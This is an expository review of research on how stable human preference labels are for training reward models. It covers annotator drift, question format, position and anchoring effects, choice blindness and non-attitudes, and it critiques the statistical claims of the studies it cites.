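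Annotators can also learn without anyone correcting their answers. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues aimed at teenagers. Over four weeks, each person labeled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others, and then the first 30 again from scratch.

The annotators became faster and more confident, but they kept only 65% of their original labels. Their self-agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.44. Markiewicz and colleagues point out that low self-agreement can be a good sign here, since people who never change their labels can't be improving. Some changes went in a consistent direction. Annotators used the label "liking" 25% less often in the second round and "labeling" (the name of another technique) 46% more often. In several cases they replaced "liking"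 with "labeling", and the researchers think they were swapping a vague impression for a more specific technique.

Agreement between annotators had barely increased overall by the end, with alpha going from 0.319 to 0.327. It rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among the experts (psychologists and communication specialists) and stayed flat among the others. If annotators were all learning to recognize the same techniques, agreement should have increased more, so their growing confidence is weak evidence that their labels improved.

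Markiewicz and colleagues also gave language models either the early or the late labels as training examples and found that the late ones worked slightly better. But they scored the models against labels that the same annotators had produced in the middle of the project. The researchers had held a question-and-answer session after the first 30 dialogues, so the early labels came before it and the middle and late labels came after. The late labels may have worked better because they followed the same conventions as the test labels, whether or not those conventions were right.

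### Different people, or people under strain

Turnover can change a team's labels considerably even if no annotator's preferences change. Suppose half of a project's labels come from people who choose the longer reply 80% of the time and half from people who choose it 40% of the time. Overall, the longer reply is chosen 60% of the time. If most of the second group leaves and its share of the labels falls to a tenth, that figure rises to 76%. A reward model trained on the new labels would learn a stronger preference for length.

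Turnover is especially likely to shift the labels when the team is small. At one stage of Bai and colleagues' project, about 20 crowdworkers had produced roughly 80% of the data, so a few departures could have changed the labels noticeably. Bai and colleagues believe that the quality of their workforce probably improved over time, which makes it harder to tell how much of the apparent progress came from better models. They also suspect that experienced workers, whom they had discouraged from repeating themselves, moved on to more unusual conversations. If so, even a worker with fixed preferences would have been judging different kinds of conversations by the end.

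Strain from the work may also change evaluators' preferences. Someone who reads distressing conversations for weeks might start to prefer gentler or more emotional replies, and colleagues on the same project might shift in the same direction. Averaging over evaluators wouldn't remove this bias, because they would all share it. Two studies give some reason for concern about strain. Bai and colleagues warned crowdworkers who tried to provoke harmful replies that they might see upsetting content, and often invited them to switch tasks. Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators rated their workload about a fifth higher in the second round than in the first, and reported more frustration.

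Strain may change which replies evaluators prefer, but this is only a hypothesis. Researchers could audit released models for unusually emotional language, using thresholds set in advance, but a model might have learned such language from many other sources. They could test the hypothesis more convincingly by recording how evaluators are feeling and showing them the same pairs of replies in calm and stressful weeks.

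### Telling the causes apart

To find out why labels are drifting, a developer could mix a fixed set of old comparisons into every week's work and record who answers them, since different causes should produce different patterns in the answers.

| What has changed | Labels on new pairs | One person's answers to the fixed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, apart from noise | No trend | Reversals in both directions, at a steady rate |
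| The outputs | Trend | No trend |
| The workforce | Trend | No trend, though the team's combined answers move |
| Evaluators' skill | Trend | Trend, mainly on pairs where one output contains a clear error |
| Evaluators' tastes or standards | Trend | Trend, including on pairs without clear errors |

Even a trend in the bottom row wouldn't show whether evaluators had changed their minds or learned which answers the developer wanted. It would help to ask them for their reasons and what they would choose if the guidelines didn't apply.

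The fixed pairs also need to look like the rest of the work. Scale AI, which managed the labeling for Ziegler and colleagues, checked its freelancers with benchmark questions it made from the untrained model's outputs. These looked the same as the real questions at first, but as training changed the model's style, labelers could in principle tell them apart and take more care over the benchmarks. Quality did slip during the project, and Ziegler and colleagues often noticed only after they had trained a model on the labels.

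## How much does the answer depend on how the question is asked?

Evaluators often give a different answer when a question is asked in a different format. But they also reverse some answers when the same question is repeated unchanged, so only the changes beyond that inconsistency can be attributed to format. Few researchers have measured both, and some of the most striking figures on format don't separate the two.

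### Rating one output or comparing two

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings and comparisons of the same 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Some crowdworkers rated each answer on its own from 1 to 7. Others saw both answers and picked the better one or called a tie. The researchers combined three people's judgments in each format and checked whether the higher-rated answer was also the one people chose. The two formats gave different results on 59% of pairs.

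Most of these mismatches involved a tie. On 45% of pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, while the two formats produced opposite winners on only 14%. Different annotators worked in each format (13 gave ratings and 13 made comparisons), so some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between annotators.

Ordinary disagreement between people could account for most of the mismatch between ratings and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth person's comparisons against the majority of three others, with half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Scoring the ratings against the comparisons in the same way gives 63.1%. Two panels of three should agree more often than one person agrees with a panel, so the format may still have had some effect. That effect was probably much smaller than it appears from the 59% figure.

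Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same 33 annotators rate single replies from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, choose between two replies or say they had no preference. The annotators, recruited through a graduate computer science course, judged 720 items from Anthropic's dialogue data, each with two possible replies. Two annotators judged each item, and the researchers reshuffled the items between formats.

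| Judgments compared | Same answer | A tie against a choice | Opposite choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's ratings and the same person's comparisons | 60% | 28% | 12% |
| Two people's comparisons | 59% | 22% | 19% |
| Two people's ratings | 54% | 32% | 14% |

In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, annotators' ratings matched their own comparisons about as often as two annotators' comparisons matched each other. But nobody repeated the task in the same format, so the effect of format can't be separated from annotators' ordinary inconsistency. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred the same reply only 68% of the time after three days, even though the format stayed the same. The two studies used different pairs and treated ties differently, but many of Dsouza and Kovatchev's mismatches might well have occurred without a change of format.

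Dsouza and Kovatchev also found that only about a quarter of the items with strong disagreement between annotators in one format also had it in the other. They concluded that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item. This conclusion seems too strong. With two annotators per item, strong disagreement is partly due to chance, and it might have occurred on different items even if the annotators had repeated the same task. The overlap was also about twice the 11% that chance alone would produce, so some items were probably hard in both formats.

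### Why someone might rate A higher and choose B

Ordinary inconsistency can produce this contradiction even if the format makes no difference. An evaluator may also have rated A just after a run of worse answers.

But seeing both answers can also give the evaluator new information. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. Answer A is fluent and detailed and gives the year as 1932, while answer B is a plain sentence that gives 1934. An evaluator who doesn't know the date and rates the answers separately might give 6 to A for its detail and 5 to B. Seeing them together, the evaluator notices that the dates conflict, looks up the right one and chooses B. The evaluator valued accuracy all along, but neither answer looked wrong on its own.

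Comparisons can also draw attention to less important features. A 200-word reply may seem reasonable until it appears next to a 50-word one, and the evaluator may then choose based on length. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people who rate answers reward density, while people who compare them care more about accuracy. In one of their own examples, however, the people comparing answers preferred the denser one, and the people rating answers marked it down.

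The format can also affect which model seems better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers from the same chatbot. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference model's, the comparison-trained reward model raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained one raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the change in which reward model came out ahead could easily be chance.

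### Do experts agree more when they compare?

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to judge 150 paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Each specialist worked on 50 paintings, first rating them from 1 to 5 and then, after a two-day break, comparing them in pairs. The researchers also used each specialist's ratings to infer a winner or a tie for the same pairs. All five specialists on a panel agreed on 42% of the direct comparisons but only 29% of those inferred from ratings. Fleiss' kappa was 0.37 for comparisons and 0.31 for ratings.

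The experts used the rating scale very differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of paintings they scored 1 or 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. A harsh expert marks down both paintings in a pair, so harshness alone doesn't affect the implied winner. But a coarse scale can remove the winner, because two paintings that both score 4 count as a tie even if the expert clearly prefers one. Even an expert who spread 50 paintings evenly over the five scores would tie 18% of the pairs.

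Some of the extra agreement may also come from practice, since every expert made the comparisons after the ratings. The comparisons also took about 108 hours in total, against seven for the ratings. In that time, Zhao and colleagues could have collected about 15 sets of ratings and averaged them.

Unlike Dsouza and Kovatchev, Zhao and colleagues repeated some items within a format. Individual experts gave the same answer on 78–93% of repeated pairs, with at least ten other pairs in between. Zhao and colleagues plan to release the raw judgments, which would let other researchers check how often each expert's comparisons contradicted that expert's own ratings. If that happened much more often than the 7–22% of the time that experts changed their answer on a repeated comparison, it would be much better evidence of a format effect than any of the figures above, though inconsistency in the ratings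 themselves would cause some of the contradictions.

### Order on the screen

Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) tested for position effects in *PARIKSHA*, a large evaluation of chatbots in ten Indian languages, by repeating 10% of the comparisons with the answers in the opposite order. On average, more than 90% of the human verdicts stayed the same.

This probably overstates how consistent each person was, because the project took a majority vote of three people on every comparison. If three interchangeable people each give their usual answer 86% of the time, their majority verdict will repeat 90% of the time, but each person's answer will repeat only 76%. Watts and colleagues also don't say whether the same people judged both orders.

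*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) had 75 crowdworkers each judge 15 pairs of answers in both orders. On 20% of pairs, workers chose whichever answer was on one particular side both times, so their preference reversed when the order did. The paper reports this figure only for the side where it was more common, which puts the total reversal rate between 20% and 40%. A total near 20% would indicate a clear position bias, but ordinary inconsistency would be enough to explain a total near 40%, because workers would then have favored each side about equally often.

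An apparent preference for one position can also reflect a difference in the quality of the answers. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators chose the first reply 43% of the time and the second 37%, but they gave the first replies slightly higher ratings when they saw each reply alone. Position effects in people therefore look modest. By contrast, AI judges in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reversed 24–53% of their verdicts when the order was swapped and they couldn't declare a tie.

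### Instructions

A change of wording is harder to interpret, because the new wording may change what people are judging. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of paths that a delivery vehicle could take across a grid, earning and losing points on the way. Three groups learned the same scoring rules and judged the same pairs, but each group answered a different question: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

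The researchers measured how well two rules predicted people's choices, rather than counting changed answers. One rule favors the path that earns more points, and the other favors the path with fewer bad decisions, even if it hasn't led to a good result yet. Asking about immediate outcomes shifted choices slightly, but statistically significantly, toward the points rule. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect. Each group had only nine people and the test treated every answer as independent, so even the significant result is tentative. In a follow-up where chance affected the vehicle's route, neither of the new questions significantly shifted choices toward its intended rule.

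Other changes had clearer effects. In a separate experiment with about 40 people per group, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues showed people either each path's points or how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones. People's choices moved toward the rule that matched the displayed number, although nobody had told them to use it. Training people to apply a rule also shifted their choices toward it, but on a new task the effect was significant only for the points rule. The researchers suspect that the effort of applying the decision rule tired people out.

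None of this means that people's preferences are unstable. The scoring rules were the same throughout, and a person can sensibly prefer one path for its immediate outcome and another for the decisions made along it. Similarly, a developer who replaces "Which reply is better?" with "Which reply is more accurate?" should expect some labels to change. A fairer test of stability changes the words but keeps the meaning. Even that kind of rewording shifted some people's harm ratings in a small survey for *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*.

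### Interface

Better tools don't necessarily make evaluators agree more. In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) worked with six trained annotators at Google who had spent six months choosing the best of five summaries. The researchers asked the annotators what would help, then built an interface with more readable text and a highlighting tool. Clicking a word highlighted it everywhere in the article and the summaries, so annotators could quickly see where the texts overlapped.

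Average kappa fell from 0.59 with the old interface to 0.46 with the new one. But annotators also switched from picking one top summary to ranking as many of the top summaries as they liked, and they worked on a different batch of 500 documents. They were also new to the tool, and kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items. Because the documents were different, we can't tell from the pilot how many choices the interface changed. To measure that, annotators would need to do the same task on the same documents in both interfaces, with half starting on each.

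All six annotators said the highlighting was useful, yet one never used it and another made 509 of the 1,836 highlights. Gooding and colleagues suspect that annotators may have felt pressure to praise a tool their employer had built. The new interface also recorded how often annotators changed their top choice before submitting it. The frequency of these changes was significantly related to how much annotators agreed with each other. Developers could use these changes to help find choices that were hard to make, without paying for a second judgment.

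### What else the evaluator has just seen

An evaluator's standards can change with the outputs they have already seen, as one annotator on the Estonian subjectivity project suspected, or with a note beside the current pair. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* describes another experiment, in which 75 crowdworkers saw a false statement that 85% of people thought one system's answer was better. Each pair appeared twice, with the statement favoring a different answer each time. The workers chose whichever answer the statement favored on 47% of pairs.

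The researchers compare this with the 25% expected from random guessing. But someone with a firm preference who ignored the statement would score zero, because they would choose the same answer both times. The order experiment offers a better baseline. If workers reverse their preference on 20–40% of pairs anyway, and half of those reversals happen to follow the statement, inconsistency alone would produce a score of 10–20%. The false majority therefore seems to have swayed many choices.

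In a third experiment, however, the note was an irrelevant remark, such as that one system likes to eat apples and oranges, and workers still followed it on 35% of pairs. Perhaps any mention of an answer drew attention to it, or workers assumed that the remark was a hint. Only about 12 of the 47 points would then come from the note's information about other people's opinions. A model's critique could likewise affect a choice just by mentioning one of the answers, whether or not its argument is good.

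### Do evaluators notice when someone swaps their choice?

In a choice-blindness experiment, a researcher secretly replaces what a person chose with what they rejected, then asks them to explain the choice. In the original experiment, people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with preference labels. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's dataset, shown side by side. On half of the trials, the next page showed a single reply under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and asked for a reason. On four of those trials, the reply shown was the one they had rejected.

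Participants failed to report 182 of the 200 swaps (91%, 95% confidence interval 86–94%). Thirty-nine of the 50 participants missed all four. Explanations for swapped choices were about as long as those for genuine choices and took about as long to write. Wu sorted the explanations by which reply they seemed to describe.

| Explanation | Trials | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
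| Describes the reply they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% | "It went into further details on what Columbus wanted to do" |
| Describes the reply on the page | 42 | 21% | "It provides a clear list of steps" |
| Too vague to tell | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

One participant judged two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star. They chose a reply about the planet Venus, but the next page showed them a different one, which called Lucifer itself a planet and the brightest thing in the night sky after the moon. The participant praised this reply as specific and accurate.

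Some people may have noticed swaps they didn't report. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly objected, so someone who just criticized the reply shown counted as having missed it. Nine people who never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterward, although the questionnaire could have made them suspicious. The categories are also approximate, because language models did the initial sorting, with manual checks.

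### What the missed swaps imply

Wu argues that the experiment challenges the assumption that annotators have stable preferences. But participants had only just read two unfamiliar replies, and the page no longer showed them side by side. They may have forgotten which wording belonged to which reply, or trusted the heading. They also had to write something to continue, and people can praise a reply without preferring it. In 69 trials, people gave reasons that fit their original choice, which suggests that they remembered what they liked and didn't check the page carefully. Only 42 explanations clearly fit the swapped reply.

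The preferences may also have been weak from the start. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, little better than chance, so many of the pairs may have been close calls. Someone who barely prefers one reply has little reason to object when the page shows the other.

The original choices were also recorded before the swaps. Wu calls unreported swaps a corrupted training signal and separately tested how corrupted labels affect reward models, but an ordinary labeling form doesn't switch people's answers. The experiment shows that annotators often wouldn't notice if one did, but it doesn't measure how often they would choose differently if they compared the same two replies again.

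A second comparison would answer that question. After a delay, participants could see both replies again and choose the better one, with no mention of their earlier choice. The pairs should include some that first appeared with an honest reasons page and some that appeared with a swapped one.

| Why people miss the swap | Same choice again after an honest page | Same choice again after a swapped page |
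|---|---|---|
| They forgot the wording or trusted the page | Often | Just as often |
| They had only a weak preference | Less often | Just as rarely |
| The swap changed their preference | Often | Less often |

More than one of these explanations could be true. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping people's choices between faces affected their later choices, so a real change of preference is plausible. Keeping both replies on the reasons page, with the wrong one marked as chosen, would help test the memory explanation, because people could reread them.

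Wu leaves retesting to future work, which would need a larger study. If people repeat 68% of their choices after an honest page, a researcher would need about 360 pairs with each kind of page for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 58% after a swapped page, and more if each person judged several pairs.

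## What do inconsistent answers reveal about the preference behind them?

An evaluator who chooses answer A today and answer B next week may have a steady preference but have made a mistake one of those times. They may have formed a new preference each time, depending on what they noticed. Or they may have no preference and have chosen only because the form required an answer. Developers can average out mistakes by collecting more labels, but this won't recover a preference if the evaluators don't have one.

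### Three explanations for a reversal

The idea of a steady preference with mistakes comes from random-utility theory, a standard way to model choices. The theory assumes that each option has a fixed value to a person, but that their impression of that value varies randomly and they pick whichever option seems better at the time. The Bradley-Terry formula is one version of this theory. Under the theory, someone who picks A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, and their labels are worth training on.

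The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations seem relevant. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown in 1971 that people would choose one gamble over another and then bid more for the one they had turned down.

The political scientist Philip Converse proposed in 1964 that some people have no opinion to report. He compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times and found little correlation on several issues, as if many people had answered at random. Later researchers suggested that people give such answers, known as non-attitudes, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Weak opinions or real changes of mind could also produce low correlations, so the correlations alone don't prove that people had no opinion.

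Ghafouri and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that preference labels contain a mixture of all three, and that developers should find out what their labels contain before deciding how to combine them. The explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Same question again | Same question in new words | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference, reported with error | Mostly the same answer, unless the pair is close | No more reversals than without the new words | More reversals than on easy pairs |
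| Preference constructed while answering | Same answer if the same considerations come to mind | Extra reversals, often in a direction the wording predicts | Most reversals where each option has a different strength |
| No preference | Matches about as often as guessing would produce | The same | No more reversals than on pairs others find easy |

A single self-agreement rate isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. If we ignore ties, the 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* would result if everyone had an 80% chance of picking their favored reply on every pair. It would also result if people always picked the same reply on 36% of pairs and flipped a coin on the other 64%. Asking three times wouldn't help, because all three answers would match on 52% of pairs in both cases. Asking four times would help, because the answers would split two against two on 15% of pairs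 in the first case and 24% in the second.

Changing the wording of a question helps identify constructed preferences. An evaluator might pick A 95% of the time when the wording brings accuracy to mind and 55% of the time when it brings brevity to mind. If both wordings are used equally often, they pick A 75% of the time, just like someone with a weak but steady preference. But they give the same answer twice about 71% of the time when the wording stays the same and only 55% when it changes, while the person with the steady preference does so 63% of the time in both cases.

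Studies have ruled out guessing on some questions. When Boerstler and colleagues repeatedly asked participants which of two patients should get a kidney, participants gave their usual answer far more often than they would have by guessing, even on controversial pairs. But the researchers didn't vary the wording, so participants could have either held fixed preferences or constructed similar ones each time.

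### Identical replies with different ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. One is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which contains 8,011 conversations between about 1,400 people and 21 language models. Participants wrote a prompt, rated up to four models' replies, and continued with the model they rated highest. In later turns they rated two replies from that model. They rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a hidden score from 1 to 100.

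The project had no planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a text-similarity measure to find near-duplicates that the same person had rated. Ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). The researchers also report that the median participant was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, and conclude that inconsistency is routine.

The 56% seems to come from a different and much larger set of pairs. An appendix lists 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. Even when the threshold requires a perfect match, 26,582 pairs remain. These can't be repeated ratings of the same reply, because 66,614 of the 68,371 replies that Kirk and colleagues collected were unique. Participants also rarely retyped a prompt, so most of the pairs must be different replies to one prompt, rated side by side. If a participant scored two such replies 20 points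 apart, they preferred one to the other, and the gap shouldn't count as an inconsistency.

The smaller set may have a milder version of this problem. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies, and in 44 of those the replies also came from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified these 44 by hand.

| Classification | Pairs | Share | Average difference | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
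| Non-attitude | 25 | 57% | 36.5 points | A polite reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 32% | 33.1 points | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 9% | 31.0 points | A reply that only repeated the user's question, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 2% | 22.0 points | A reply agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

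The 57% classed as non-attitudes and the 2% classed as genuine are shares of these pairs, not of all labels. The researchers chose the pairs because their ratings differed by at least 15 points, which excludes everyone who rated a reply the same way twice. They don't report how many identical replies received consistent ratings, so even the overall rate of inconsistency on identical text is unknown. The 44 pairs also aren't independent, since the three ratings of the greeting alone make three pairs.

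The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment of the content, because one criterion was whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They decided that nobody could have one about a routine greeting, so they took large differences there as a sign of non-attitudes. All 18 pairs with generic content were classified as non-attitudes, and none of the 18 pairs with subjective, value-laden or task-based content were. This pattern largely follows from how Ghafouri and colleagues defined their categories, though they see it as evidence that the categories are meaningful.

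Someone who rates the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 may still have a preference. They might think the greeting is adequate but not know where "adequate" belongs on the slider. If so, they would reliably choose it over a rude or nonsensical reply. A comparison would reveal that preference, even though the ratings look random.

The slider could also have produced some of the differences. Kirk and colleagues found a spike of scores at exactly 50, where the slider starts, from people who hadn't moved it. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues publish include a 50. After the first turn, participants rated two replies from the same model together, and these could be identical. Someone who saw the same greeting twice might have rated one copy and left the other at 50. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the ratings as coming from separate occasions, but they matched pairs by person,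 prompt, reply and model, which could also pair identical replies rated together.

Matching in this way also doesn't ensure that the earlier conversation was the same. One participant scored a reply 90 one time and 59 another when it offered to move on from a discussion of slavery. That offer might be welcome after a long argument but could seem evasive after a sincere question.

### Similar prompts with different ratings

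The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Americans rated 150 prompts from 0 to 100 on how harmful it would be for an AI to give a helpful and accurate answer. No participant rated the same prompt twice.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. They found seven pairs and judged three to be the same request in different words. For those three pairs, a person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases.

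| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding safety systems in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One person rated the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. Ghafouri and colleagues take such differences as direct evidence that people construct their judgments from surface details. But without repeated ratings of the same wording, we can't know how often ratings would differ by 30 points even if the wording didn't change.

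Only the two reactor prompts differed much in average score, which is the clearest sign of a wording effect. One version scored 15 points lower than the other. The two security prompts had almost the same average, so if the wording affected people, it raised some scores about as much as it lowered others.

The prompts may not be equivalent, either. To create the dataset, Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of several thousand prompts, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two versions of each. Some of the similar pairs could therefore be versions that were meant to differ in harm. One of the security prompts specifies that the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses, while the other asks for detailed steps. In the reactor pair, the version with the lower average presents the goal as maximizing power output, which might sound more legitimate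 than overriding controls while ignoring alarms.

Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt in each of the remaining four pairs to be more harmful than the other. People rated the supposedly worse prompt more than 15 points lower in 7.9% of cases, which the researchers attribute to non-attitudes. One person gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a much more graphic version.

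It is hard to see a sensible reason for that. Other cases are less clear, because a single researcher decided which prompt was worse. For example, the researcher expected a question about self-injury to seem less harmful if the user said they wanted to avoid the risks, but a participant might not have believed the user.

Guessing can explain only a minority of these ratings. If people picked numbers at random across the whole scale, they would rate the worse prompt more than 15 points lower about 36% of the time. They did so 7.9% of the time, so even if all of those ratings were guesses, at most about 22% of the cases could have been guesses overall. People rated the worse prompt more than 15 points higher 27% of the time, and in most of the remaining cases they rated the two prompts about the same.

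Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people, using two pairs of reworded prompts. Average ratings shifted by 17.7 points across the two pairs, but the effect was significant for only one. Only two participants (about 13%) changed either rating by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with such a large average shift.

### Are consistent raters just strict?

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that inconsistent raters are more lenient about harm, so their ratings skew the results toward leniency instead of canceling out. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They then divided how much each person's ratings varied within a theme by how much they varied within random groups of the same number of prompts. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as among unrelated prompts.

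People with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a person's ratio and their average rating was −0.65.

But this ratio doesn't measure whether people repeat their answers, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harm, and a careful rater should score them differently. Someone who distinguishes a question about protecting children online from one about gaining their trust will look less consistent than someone who marks both as dangerous. In the researchers' statistical model, differences between themes account for about half of the variation in the ratio, and differences between people for only about a tenth. We would expect this if some themes contain a wider range of prompts than others.

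Strict raters might also look consistent because they have little room to vary. Dividing by each person's own variation only partly corrects for this, since someone who rates everything between 90 and 100 will also vary little in the random groups.

In a hypothetical set of 150 prompts, 30 are harmless and fit no theme, and the other 120 are spread over five themes. A strict rater gives 0 to the harmless prompts and 100 to all the others. A lenient rater gives 100 to the worst six prompts in each theme and 0 to everything else. Each rater gives one score to 120 prompts and the other score to 30, so their ratings vary equally overall. But the strict rater's ratio is 0, because their ratings never vary within a theme, while the lenient rater's is about 1.2. By this measure the lenient rater is less consistent than chance, even if both raters would give exactly the same answers again.

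The researchers then tested whether excluding inconsistent raters would change which prompts a majority rates as harmful (above 50). They repeatedly drew groups of five from all the raters, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half. The headline result is that removing inconsistent raters flipped the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. But according to the appendix, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11 (7%). The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two.

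Some of these flips would probably have happened after removing any half of the raters, because labels on closely divided prompts change easily. The researchers don't report a comparison with random halves. Even if removing the less consistent half flipped more labels than removing a random half, that wouldn't show that the remaining labels were better, since the more consistent half was also stricter. A developer who filtered raters this way might just be choosing a stricter safety policy.

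### Could better statistics or more careful raters solve the problem?

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a richer statistical model could handle inconsistent answers, for instance by estimating a separate error rate for each evaluator. They reply that different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies. Developers should exclude non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fix the interface or screen annotators if the problem is a measurement artifact. This is a good reason to distinguish the causes, but a statistical model could do that too, with one term for guessing and another for the effect of wording. Estimating those terms would require answers to the same repeated and reworded questions that they want developers to ask.

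Another objection is that errors average out over many labels. They reply, correctly, that systematic effects don't. If one wording lowers most people's ratings by 15 points, the average of a thousand ratings will still include that shift, and will show it more precisely than the average of ten. The reactor prompts are an example only if they are requests for the same thing.

A simpler explanation is that people weren't paying attention, and attention checks don't rule this out. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistencies even among people who had passed such checks. Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed any of three checks, and the remaining 100 clearly distinguished harmful test prompts (average rating 92) from harmless ones (7). But someone who stops reading on one prompt in ten would still pass three checks about 73% of the time, and would answer carelessly on at least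 one prompt in 19% of pairs.

The Goldman Sachs questions are better evidence against inattention. Random lapses in attention should affect them about as often as the other prompts, but only 5% of people rated them more than 30 points apart, compared with 22–24% for the security and reactor prompts. So lapses probably explain only a minority of the large differences, unless people were more likely to skim the technical prompts.

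### Which claims need repeated questions?

These datasets support some claims about unstable preferences, but testing most of the important claims requires asking the same people the same questions again.

| Claim | Evidence so far | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| People sometimes rate identical text very differently | Supported by 65 pairs in PRISM, though unmoved sliders may explain some | Planned repeats on separate days |
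| Many labels are non-attitudes | Not established, because the sample included only inconsistent ratings | At least four answers per question, on easy and close pairs |
| Wording changes judgments more than ordinary inconsistency does | Suggested by the reactor prompts | Reworded questions alongside unchanged repeats |
| Inconsistent raters are more lenient | Not established, because the measure depends on how people use the scale | Self-agreement on repeated prompts |
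| Majority harm labels depend on who does the rating | Supported, with 17 labels changed by keeping only half the raters | A comparison with random halves, to see whether consistency matters |

Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 labeling project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is enough to catch people who are mostly guessing but not to measure consistency precisely. Someone who would repeat 75% of their answers in the long run could easily score anywhere from 55% to 90% on 20 repeats.

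Evaluators who repeat only about half of their two-way choices are probably giving non-attitudes, meaning answers with no real preference behind them. But judging evaluators by this rate alone would be unfair to those who happen to get close pairs, where even fixed preferences produce many reversals. The repeats should therefore include pairs on which nearly everyone else agrees. An evaluator who is inconsistent only on close pairs may still have real preferences, while one who is just as inconsistent on the easy pairs is probably guessing.

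## How much do unstable labels harm a reward model?

Unstable labels do limited harm to a reward model if the errors are random, because random errors mostly shrink the gaps between the model's scores without changing which output scores higher. Errors that evaluators share are more harmful, because collecting more labels doesn't remove them.

### From agreement to accuracy

The simplest model of label error assumes that every pair has one true answer, that each label matches it with probability q, and that evaluators make mistakes independently. Two labels then agree at the rate given by the earlier formula for self-agreement:

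agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other on 72% of summary comparisons, which gives a probability q of about 0.83 that a single labeler is right. The majority of three labelers is right with probability q³ + 3q²(1 − q), or 92%.

No one can check the 92% directly, because the correct labels are unknown, but the model also predicts how often the majority will agree with a researcher. If the researcher is also right 83% of the time, the two will agree 78% of the time (0.92 × 0.83 + 0.08 × 0.17). On comparisons with enough labels to test this, Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%.

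The small shortfall could come from a mix of easy and hard pairs, because voting adds little when the answer is obvious or everyone is guessing. If two people agreed 80% of the time on half the pairs and 64% on the rest, average agreement would still be 72%, but the predicted agreement between majority and researcher would fall to 77.5%.

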